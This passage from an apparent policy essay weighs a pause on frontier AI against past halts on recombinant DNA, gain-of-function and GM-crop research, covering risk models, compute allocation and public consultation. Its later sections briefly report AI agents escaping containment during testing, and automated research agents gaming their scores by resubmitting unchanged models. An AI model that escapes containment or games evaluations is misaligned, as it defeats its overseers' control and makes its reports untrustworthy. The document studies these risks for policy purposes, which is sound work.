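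The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 with no policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for missing the deadline. The administration released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspension in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up an independent review body. The policy is dated 20 July and gives agencies 90 days from then to set up the body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance for research institutions. If they met the November deadline, a suspension meant to last about four months would have lasted eighteen.

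The policy permanently prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and creates a review for projects that might turn out to be dangerous. Wain-Hobson (2026) writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that Fouchier and Kawaoka's bird flu experiments would now be forbidden. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the definitions are too broad and warns that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

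The order set up no research programme on risks or benefits, so the long delay produced no new evidence. The rules for research without federal money are looser. The U.S. Government requires institutions that receive federal life-science funding to identify any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work funded from other sources and report it every year. It only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight, and warns that those that don't may lose eligibility for federal money later. A working group will explore further measures, although the full strategy had been due almost nine months before the policy came out. The review body improves on the earlier arrangements because its members must have no conflicts of interest and it can audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is harmless.

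### What the inquiries changed

| Halt | Who chose the research questions | Who paid | Did results arrive in time? | Did they change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Scientists in the field | NIH, with the National Science Foundation supporting the conference | Data on hazards did not, but the idea of weakened bacteria did | Yes, the idea made it possible to resume |
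| Bird flu, 2012–2013 | National authorities, for safety reviews only | Governments | In some countries | They affected laboratory conditions more than the choice to resume |
| US funding pause, 2014–2017 | NIH and its advisory board | NIH | Yes, more than a year before the pause ended | They narrowed the work that needed extra review |
| US suspension since 2025 | Nobody, as there was no programme | No programme to fund | There were none to wait for | Officials chose a ban without them |

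None of these halts had a rule, set in advance, that a particular finding would keep it in place. Gryphon's study could inform the advisory board, but no estimate of risk, however high, would automatically have prolonged the pause. Without such a rule, whoever controls the decision can resume work if the findings are reassuring and call for better precautions, rather than a longer pause, if they are not.

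Choosing who sets the research questions is difficult because the people with the most expertise may also have a stake in the answers. Berg's committee knew the techniques well enough to see that weakened bacteria would help, which a panel of outsiders might have missed. NIH had comparable expertise in 2014, but it had also spent years defending gain-of-function research. A sponsor could let experts propose studies and have a body with no stake in the work choose and fund them. In 1975, the missing knowledge was in microbial ecology, so the research needed outsiders for their expertise as well as their impartiality.

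### Where the comparison with commercial AI fails

The US government could stop gain-of-function projects by withholding grants. It lacks this leverage over frontier AI companies, which are funded by investment and sales. Even in biology, according to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research, including work the government does not fund, would require new legislation.

The AI companies also have far more to lose by waiting. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and cites Boeing, which concealed the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The history of recombinant DNA supports this distinction. Boyer signed the letter in 1974 and co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. If the technique had been discovered a few years later, some of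 the people asked to stop would have had to consider their shareholders' interests.

The most important difference is that biologists could make their work safer while giving up little of scientific value, and AI developers have no equivalent method. A weakened bacterium can copy DNA well enough for an experiment even though it can hardly survive outside the laboratory. But the skill that lets a model find and repair software flaws also helps it break into other people's computers, and removing that skill would remove much of what customers pay for. Physical containment carries over better, since a company can cut its training systems off from the internet, as OpenAI did in October. However, AI agents can search for flaws in their containment, which bacteria can't do, and OpenAI's agents found several ways out when the company told them to try.

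## How much safety a pause can buy, and at what cost

In 1975, a weakened bacterium let biologists resume their work. AI developers have nothing like it, so researchers would have to develop new safety methods during a moratorium on frontier AI. The moratorium's value depends largely on how fast they can do so.

### Where the freed compute goes

Suppose a developer uses 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% for capability research and 10% for safety research. If a moratorium stops the capability research and the developer moves that compute to safety research, the safety share rises to 40%. Customers get the same service as before, but they wait longer for a better one.

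Safety research now has four times as much compute, but it probably won't go four times as fast, because researchers tend to run their most promising experiments first. If output grows with the square root of compute, the pace doubles, and a six-month pause yields a year's work at the old rate. If the company gave the freed compute to customers instead, they would have 90% of the total and safety research would still have 10%, so six months would yield six months' work.

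The doubling depends on researchers being able to use the extra chips. They may not be able to if the main shortage is of people who can design good experiments, or of ideas worth testing.

| What limits safety research | Pace with four times the compute | Work done in six months, at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, with no diminishing returns | 4 times | 24 months |
| Compute, with output growing as its square root | 2 times | 12 months |
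| Compute for half of the work (square root), other things for the rest | 1.5 times | 9 months |
| Staff or ideas only | unchanged | 6 months |

A shortage of staff is easier to relieve than a shortage of ideas. A company can move its capability researchers to safety research along with its chips, as Anthropic has begun to do on a small scale. But those researchers need time to learn a new field, which could use up much of the gain from a six-month pause. If ideas are scarce, the pause mainly gives researchers time to think.

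### Four rules for slowing a developer

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes four rules the US government could impose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group.

- **Pause:** companies stop improving frontier models, for example by spending all their compute on outside customers.
- **Minimum shares:** at least 70% of compute goes to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research.
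- **Lag:** companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **Risk cap:** independent assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

The group regards the pause as a stopgap until one of the other rules is ready. The simplest version of the pause gives no extra compute to safety research, because regulators know far less about the projects than the company does and would struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

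To address this problem for the minimum shares, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would then be paying for research that also helped its competitors. The allowance could start at 5%, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise once the arrangement worked.

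A moratorium could apply the same rule to freed compute. But companies would keep their best secret methods out of the published experiments, so the results might be of little use for understanding their real systems. Publication would also give foreign rivals any capability advances.

### A model of research and danger

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares such rules by modeling a single company during the period in which AI takes over AI research. That period begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control.

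Capability research speeds up with the square root of the compute it receives, and also as the company's own models get better at research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. The danger at any moment is:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

The hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not already occurred. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A pause, while it lasts, removes the danger of moving to a stronger model, but the current model remains dangerous. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over that period.

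Gan, an economist, takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, or an H of 1.386. The project guesses that a system of risk caps could lower that chance to about 40%, or an H of 0.511. Gan treats that improvement as the effect of a 12-month pause with an ordinary safety effort, and works backwards to find that each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. Twelve such months leave 36% of the original 1.386, or 0.493, and running the existing model during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

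The 8.3% figure comes from a judgment that a year or so of extra time would help a great deal, not from measurement, so the model cannot be evidence that a pause works. It is useful for showing what follows from that judgment, and what goes wrong if safety research is less productive.

If the company moves its capability compute to safety research during the pause, knowledge accumulates about 2.2 times as fast, and a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. The same formula gives a risk of about 37% for a six-month pause. If safety research were half as productive, and the risk at full speed were still 75%, a six-month pause would lower the risk to about 55%. At a quarter of the productivity, it would lower it to about 65%. The six-month pause requested in 2023 could thus lower the risk by 10 to 38 percentage points, depending on how productive safety research is, which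 nobody knows.

### Comparing six rules

Gan splits the AI Futures Project's pause into two versions and adds a rule, the safety minimum, that moves compute from customers to safety research without slowing development. Every other rule delays some stage of development by up to a year. The table shows how far each rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75%, in the main scenario and across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works.

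| Rule | Fall in the main scenario (points) | Range across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 | fall of 15 to 71 |
| Pause, freed compute to safety research | 55 | fall of 21 to 68 |
| Safety minimum only | 29 | fall of 7 to 44 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 12 | fall of 6 to 17 |
| Limit on monthly danger | 11 | rise of 24 to fall of 74 |
| Older models for AI research | 7 | rise of 12 to fall of 36 |

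What the company does with the freed compute matters more than the halt itself. In the main scenario, minimum shares do slightly better than the best pause because safety research keeps its 25% throughout, while after a pause it drops back to the usual 5%. A moratorium would achieve more if companies had to keep a larger safety effort afterwards. The pause has a small advantage when safety research is weak. It adds extra months near the start, when the current model is still fairly safe, whereas minimum shares also lengthen the time the company spends with dangerous models.

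The limit on monthly danger gives inconsistent results because it slows the company only once its models are already dangerous. If research is unproductive, the company spends years just below the limit, and the risk accumulates.

In the model, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 points even if researchers learn nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. This result depends on assuming that rapid progress is no more dangerous than gradual progress, which people who worry about an overhang would reject.

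### Promising a result before anyone knows the price

A regulator might want to promise that danger will never exceed a certain level and also that development will never fall more than a year behind schedule, so that a rival cannot overtake. It has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research is. Gan shows when this is impossible:

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times.
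2. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months altogether.
3. The company has 30 months: the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.
4. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, 30 months are not enough, and no policy can keep both promises.

A workable policy needs somewhat more than this minimum, because the company must also develop its models. Gan proposes that the company spend a year on safety research alone and then follow its original development schedule, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development that would have needed half of its chips now needs an eighth, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, Gan has not found a plan that works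 or proved that none exists.

At the 0.69 level, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Few companies could survive that long without revenue, so a government would probably have to pay for it. If research is as productive as assumed, a version with seven and a half months of pure safety research keeps both promises and also leaves an 8% risk. Customers then lose only 4% of the five-year value, but about half of the value of the first two years.

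The same dilemma applies when choosing whether a moratorium should end on a fixed date or once a safety condition is met. A fixed date sets the length of the delay but not how much safety it will bring, whereas nobody knows in advance how long it will take to meet a safety condition. In Gan's scenario, keeping danger below the limit takes a year of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

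These results also hold only if knowledge gained early still protects later models. If half of it becomes obsolete over the period, Gan's plan no longer fulfills both promises, even at the assumed productivity. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rules and that its compute grows at the usual rate, although a company forbidden to train might buy fewer chips.

The starting risk of 75% is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers gave median figures of 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk does not change the productivity thresholds if the regulator lowers the limit on danger in proportion, but it leaves far less risk for a pause to remove.

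### Whether safety research has to wait for better models

A common objection to pausing early is that researchers cannot make future models safe by studying weaker ones. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 a "gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

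Events in 2026 support his view that much remains to be learned, since the questions Anthropic faced after its July incidents concerned models it already had. There is little evidence on whether the answers will apply to much stronger models.

The AI Futures Project expects time to be more valuable later, because going too fast is then more dangerous and more capable AI can help with the safety work. Gan's calculations suggest that delaying a pause brings little benefit. If safety research stays equally productive and its findings remain useful, an immediate pause is best. Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. In that case, the best time to start is month nine, which gains about 3 points over starting immediately.

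Waiting too long does more harm. In the main scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A pause that begins after about month 16 or 17 raises the risk there, because the company spends the extra time with a dangerous model. A government could easily miss the right moment. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has fully automated coding, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

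All of this concerns timing within a period that had not clearly begun as of 2026. The project's members gave median start dates between 2027 and 2030 and disagreed about whether to slow development aggressively before then.

### Research done by AI

If AI systems can do safety research, a shortage of staff matters less, because a company can run more of them on spare chips. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic in August. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to correct in small open models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

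The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

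Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Still, the study is good evidence that AI can greatly speed up work on problems that have a reliable test. The more optimistic rows of the first table look plausible for such work.

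In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Developers may therefore be able to improve a model with the help of a weaker one.

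The researchers did not check whether the improvements survived extensive further training. They also warn that some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them takes far longer than half an hour. Safety might then improve more slowly than capability, because capability research gets results faster. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

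The decision to end a moratorium would depend on questions that have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if they were not trying to deceive anyone. Someone has to judge from laboratory tests how a model would behave in a situation where it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely create that situation to check. They also have to combine many findings that may share the same hidden error.

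People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can infer the test's purpose. When thousands of studies come from copies of the same system, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

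Gan's model assumes that safety research either adds protection or achieves nothing, so it leaves out the danger that research will mislead. If a company did a year's research in six months and drew the wrong conclusion, it might resume development with more confidence than if it had done nothing. It would be sensible to have AI search for methods while people outside the company repeat the most important experiments and challenge the overall conclusion. The number of qualified reviewers could then limit the pace, and extra compute would help only a little.

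### What the delay costs

A halt on frontier training leaves existing products in use, so its economic cost is mainly the delay in improving them. Most of the benefit is postponed rather than lost. A company that would have had a better model in January gets it in July and loses six months of the gain. But someone who dies in the meantime of a disease that the better model would have helped to cure never benefits. Amodei, who expects AI to make most major diseases curable within five to ten years, writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

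The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this cost central in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if ageing were under control. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any p below 97%.

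That figure comes from comparing immediate development with never building superintelligence, so it does not apply to a temporary moratorium. When Bostrom lets safety improve during a delay, the best waiting time is usually a few years at most. If the initial risk is low, he generally finds it best not to wait. Going ahead soon is also favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) examined the same trade-off earlier. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

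A rough calculation shows what a six-month pause would have to achieve. About 31 million people, or 0.4% of the world's population, die every six months. Suppose superintelligence would have saved all of them, the pause delays it by exactly six months, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. Counting only people now alive, the pause breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.7%. If the risk is only 1%, the pause has to lower it to about 0.6%, a cut of more than a third. If the risk is below about 0.4%, no six-month pause could be worthwhile by this measure.

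The case for a short pause therefore holds even with a very generous estimate of the medical benefits, as long as the risk is at least several percent and safety research works reasonably well. People who think the risk is negligible will reach the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. Kokotajlo told Semafor that anyone who wants the growth and abundance has to avoid the risks. If the chance of catastrophe were 75%, the expected benefits would fall by three quarters.

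In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. He explains in a note to the online version that he had also planned to analyse timing with the aim of minimising existential risk, but set this aside because the text was growing too long. Including future generations would strongly favour caution, since extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a six-month delay would do them little harm.

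People alive today care about more than their own life expectancy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader mentioned wanting one's children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Someone replied that concern for children does favour a longer delay, but that concern for one's parents favours a shorter one.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent under present circumstances. The label is only partly fair, because under many of his assumptions Bostrom recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But that pause would begin only after the developer had built the dangerous system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, a stage that developers following Bostrom's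 schedule would reach at full speed.

Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and some supporters of slowing down agree. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a LessWrong post about the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown by the United States and China, says that an ineffective pause can use up political support and a country's lead without making AI any safer. It also says that a simple slowdown is probably still better than nothing, but that managing it well would likely add more benefit than the simple slowdown provides. Similarly, in Gan's figures, a year's pause in which all compute serves customers lowers the risk by 12 points, and using the freed compute for safety research lowers it by about 43 more.

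## Tying a pause to public consultation

Even if a pause halved the risk of catastrophe, somebody would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Safety researchers can estimate that risk, but they have no special authority over how much of it other people should bear. The *Statement on Superintelligence* therefore requires "strong public buy-in" before development resumes, but it doesn't specify how to establish it. Governments can consult the public in several ways, which differ in who takes part, what participants learn beforehand and whether the result is binding.

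| Form | Who takes part | What they learn first | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comments | Anyone who writes in, often organisations with a stake | The draft rule and the reasons for it | No, but a US court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored serious comments |
| Public inquiry | Witnesses, who appear before an appointed chair | The chair hears evidence, often for months | No, the chair recommends |
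| Citizens' panel or assembly | Usually a few dozen residents, picked by lottery or by an official | Briefings and sessions with experts, over days or months | Rarely, unless a government promises to follow it |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often of several hundred, who answer the same questions before and after discussion | Balanced briefing papers and answers from experts | No |
| Referendum | Every voter who turns out | Whatever the campaigns and the press tell them | Often, depending on the country |

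Among forms of public consultation, a referendum carries the most authority, but voters usually get little help understanding the question. Members of a citizens' panel can spend weeks studying the evidence, but the rest of the population has no part in the decision. Written comments are inexpensive and can expose mistakes in a draft rule, but companies and campaign groups have far more time to write them than anyone else. An ordinary opinion poll can reach a representative sample, but respondents get almost no information before giving their views.

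### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard planned to refit a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at P3, the third of four containment levels. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings. The first was on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. The transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, telling its scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople.

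On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It applied only to the more dangerous experiments, those requiring P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, although some later accounts describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the debate's effect on Boston's biotechnology industry, notes that the council relied on a city's ordinary public health powers, which also let it remove "sources of filth".

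The council also wanted a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter how he chose its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because he thought those who knew the subject would already have taken sides. Instead, he approached residents himself, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Accounts of the board's size range from seven to nine members. Because Sullivan picked them all, the board's neutrality depended on his judgment.

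The board had the narrow task of finding out whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. *A Controversy On Tape*, a German-language study of the dispute, describes how members met twice a week and cross-examined experts from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25 hours. Meanwhile, the council extended the halt by another three months.

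Around the turn of the year the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important was requiring weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment, an idea the members had found in a University of Michigan study, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, thought these rules would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Vellucci asked for 90 more days and got 30. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that in February 1977 the council rejected his proposed total ban and then adopted the board's proposals unanimously, with his vote. The council also created a five-member committee to oversee the experiments.

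The residents reached the same conclusion as most experts, but they had little evidence for it because NIH had not yet run its experiments on the hazards. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the board relied mainly on precautions. It added a safeguard and a local overseer, and even the mayor voted for its decision. Nobody asked the rest of the city, so their views are unknown.

The halt also caused little disruption. Harvard's new laboratories would not be ready until May or June 1977, so the last extension affected only MIT. Cambridge later imposed stricter rules on private companies, but the biotechnology firm Biogen still moved there in 1983. Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee today, believes the oversight helped attract firms. He is not neutral, and many of them would probably have come for Harvard and MIT regardless, but local oversight clearly did not drive the industry away.

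### Britain's crop trials and GM Nation?

Britain combined a halt with years of field research and a much larger consultation. In the late 1990s the government and industry agreed that nobody would grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially until a series of trials called the Farm Scale Evaluations was complete. The crops carried a gene that let them survive a powerful weedkiller, so a farmer could spray the whole field and kill all the other plants. Ecologists feared this would remove the weeds and seeds that insects and birds eat.

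The researchers divided at least about 60 fields in two for each crop. The farmer grew the GM variety on one half and a conventional variety on the other, and treated each with the weedkillers suited to it. Researchers then counted weeds, seeds and small animals on both halves. The results for three spring-sown crops appeared in October 2003. GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and seeds than the conventional varieties, and fewer of some insects, such as butterflies. GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize, partly because most farmers had treated the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban.

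An independent board ran *GM Nation?*, the UK's public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, from 3 June to 18 July 2003, alongside separate reviews of the science and the economics. *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes the debate's official aim, which was to inform ministers about the range of public views, "particularly at the grass roots level". The Independent counted 675 public meetings and 36,557 feedback forms. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the board found that people were generally uneasy about GM, including whether the food was safe to eat. It also found that there was little support for growing the crops soon and that attitudes hardened as people became more involved.

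Anyone could attend a meeting, and people with strong opinions had the most reason to. To check for this bias, the organisers also convened small "narrow but deep" groups, which they presented as a control. Two critics, Campbell and Townsend, questioned whether the groups could show that the open meetings were representative. The Open University reports that the organisers then played down that claim. In February 2004, independent evaluators who had watched the planning from the inside concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

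In a representative survey of 1,363 people carried out just after the meetings, 79% agreed that organisations separate from government were needed to regulate GM food, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. The wish for independent oversight therefore went well beyond the activists.

The order of events was a bigger mistake than the open invitation. The board published its report on 24 September, and the trial results were due the following month, according to press reports collected by GMWatch (2003). Thousands of people had therefore discussed the crops without the evidence the country had waited years for. The trials measured how weedkillers affected farmland wildlife, so they could not answer questions about food safety or trust in companies.

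*On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government had pledged to consider lay views alongside expert advice. In March 2004 ministers followed the trial results for each crop, opposing the growing of the beet and the rape and approving the maize with conditions. The evidence and public opinion agreed on the beet and the rape but not on the maize, where ministers followed the evidence. Even so, farmers never grew the maize commercially, because Bayer, which owned the variety, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. The evaluators' finding, published shortly before the decision, also gave ministers a good reason to discount the debate, since a self-selected consultation is easy to dismiss even when it gets the direction of public opinion right.

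### Switzerland's five years

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops commercially, with nearly 56% in favour and majorities in every canton. The vote changed the constitution, so it bound the government. Field trials and the sale of GM food and animal feed could continue, as the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* explains. Researchers could therefore study the plants outdoors during the moratorium.

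Supporters had argued before the vote that a moratorium would allow time for missing research. The government asked for a national programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants (NRP 59), according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*. But the programme began only in December 2005, after the vote, and its final report was not due until mid-2012, a year and a half after the moratorium was set to end. In the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the government proposed extending the moratorium by three years to cover the gap.

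The researchers reported in 2012, after about 30 projects, that they had found no harm to health or the environment that was specific to genetic modification, and only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and it now runs until the end of 2030.

The reasons for extending the moratorium changed over time. By 2015 the government wanted time to develop rules that would keep GM and conventional crops apart and protect consumers' choice, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. It was willing to prepare a legal framework for cultivation if consumers became more accepting of GM crops and farmers showed real interest. In 2021 the responsible minister, Simonetta Sommaruga, cited a lack of experience with newer techniques and continuing public interest in GM-free farming, according to GMWatch. In 2025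 the House of Representatives voted 153 to 42 for the latest extension, to avoid a gap in the law while the government finished legislation on new breeding methods, Swissinfo reported. The Senate agreed with no votes against.

*Gentech-Moratorium* (2025), by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, objects that such bans block innovation without clear scientific proof of harm. The research did not find the harm that people feared, which supports the objection on safety. But voters and farmers could accept the findings and still see little reason to grow GM crops, because the expected gains were small and GM-free food had a market. Public opinion prevailed, and the evidence did not show that this was a mistake.

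Parliament's treatment of the original mandate is harder to defend. Voters approved a five-year moratorium, and Parliament has extended it to 25 years without another public vote. Opponents could have forced a referendum on an extension by collecting 50,000 signatures, but that relies on organised groups to act. Voters who approve a fixed-term moratorium on frontier AI could reasonably expect to be asked again before it became five times as long.

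### Polls on pausing AI

Evidence of public opinion on a pause comes mostly from polls, whose results depend heavily on the question asked. Landes counts roughly 45 local ballots in November 2026, but these were about data centres, not AI research.

Respondents to a 2025 poll were told that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place", and were asked whether they supported the idea, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. A September 2026 poll for Politico instead offered two options, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. One was that AI was already good enough, so development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue because of the significant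 benefits. UA.News reported the detailed results. The same month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked about Sanders and Casar's proposal, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

| Poll | Date and sample | Position tested | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025, 1,509 US adults | Temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% |
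| Politico, in UA.News | 13–15 September 2026, over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% | 31–40% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026, more than 1,300 likely US voters | Pause until a regulator exists, and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

Support was highest where the pause had a stated purpose and the pollster offered no competing benefit. Support dropped to about half when people had to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing. The polls also differ in date and country, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Even in the Politico poll, more people chose a pause than chose to continue in all six countries surveyed (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States). The poll did not cover China or most of the world's population.

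Other polls suggest that many people want something milder than a full stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them, and voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found large majorities both for strict regulation and for an immediate pause. Many respondents may have treated these two different policies as ways of asking for caution. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign on AI risk, so their questions are worth checking, though this does not make the answers false.

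It is easier to show that the public is concerned about the speed of AI development than that it supports a particular remedy. In October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". In a different poll a few weeks earlier, only half of voters said AI was developing too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). In a third poll, more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

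None of the three questions in the table specified how long the pause would last, and the Politico question also left out what would end it. A government could reasonably take the answers as permission to prepare a moratorium, but they would be much weaker support for keeping one in place for two years, once people had noticed the benefits they were going without.

### Whether laypeople can judge

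Scientists on both sides respected the work of the Cambridge board, whose members had started with no research experience. This is good evidence against the strongest version of a common objection, that frontier AI is too technical for the public to give more than a general opinion. But the board had a narrow question and a finished set of safety guidelines to examine. An AI panel would have no comparably accepted guidelines, and companies would hold much of the evidence. The panel would need the right to see unpublished test results and question embedded evaluators, much as the Cambridge board could request the universities' safety reports.

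Existing public deliberations on AI give limited guidance. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll from October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, which has little to do with frontier models. A month later, an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, published in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

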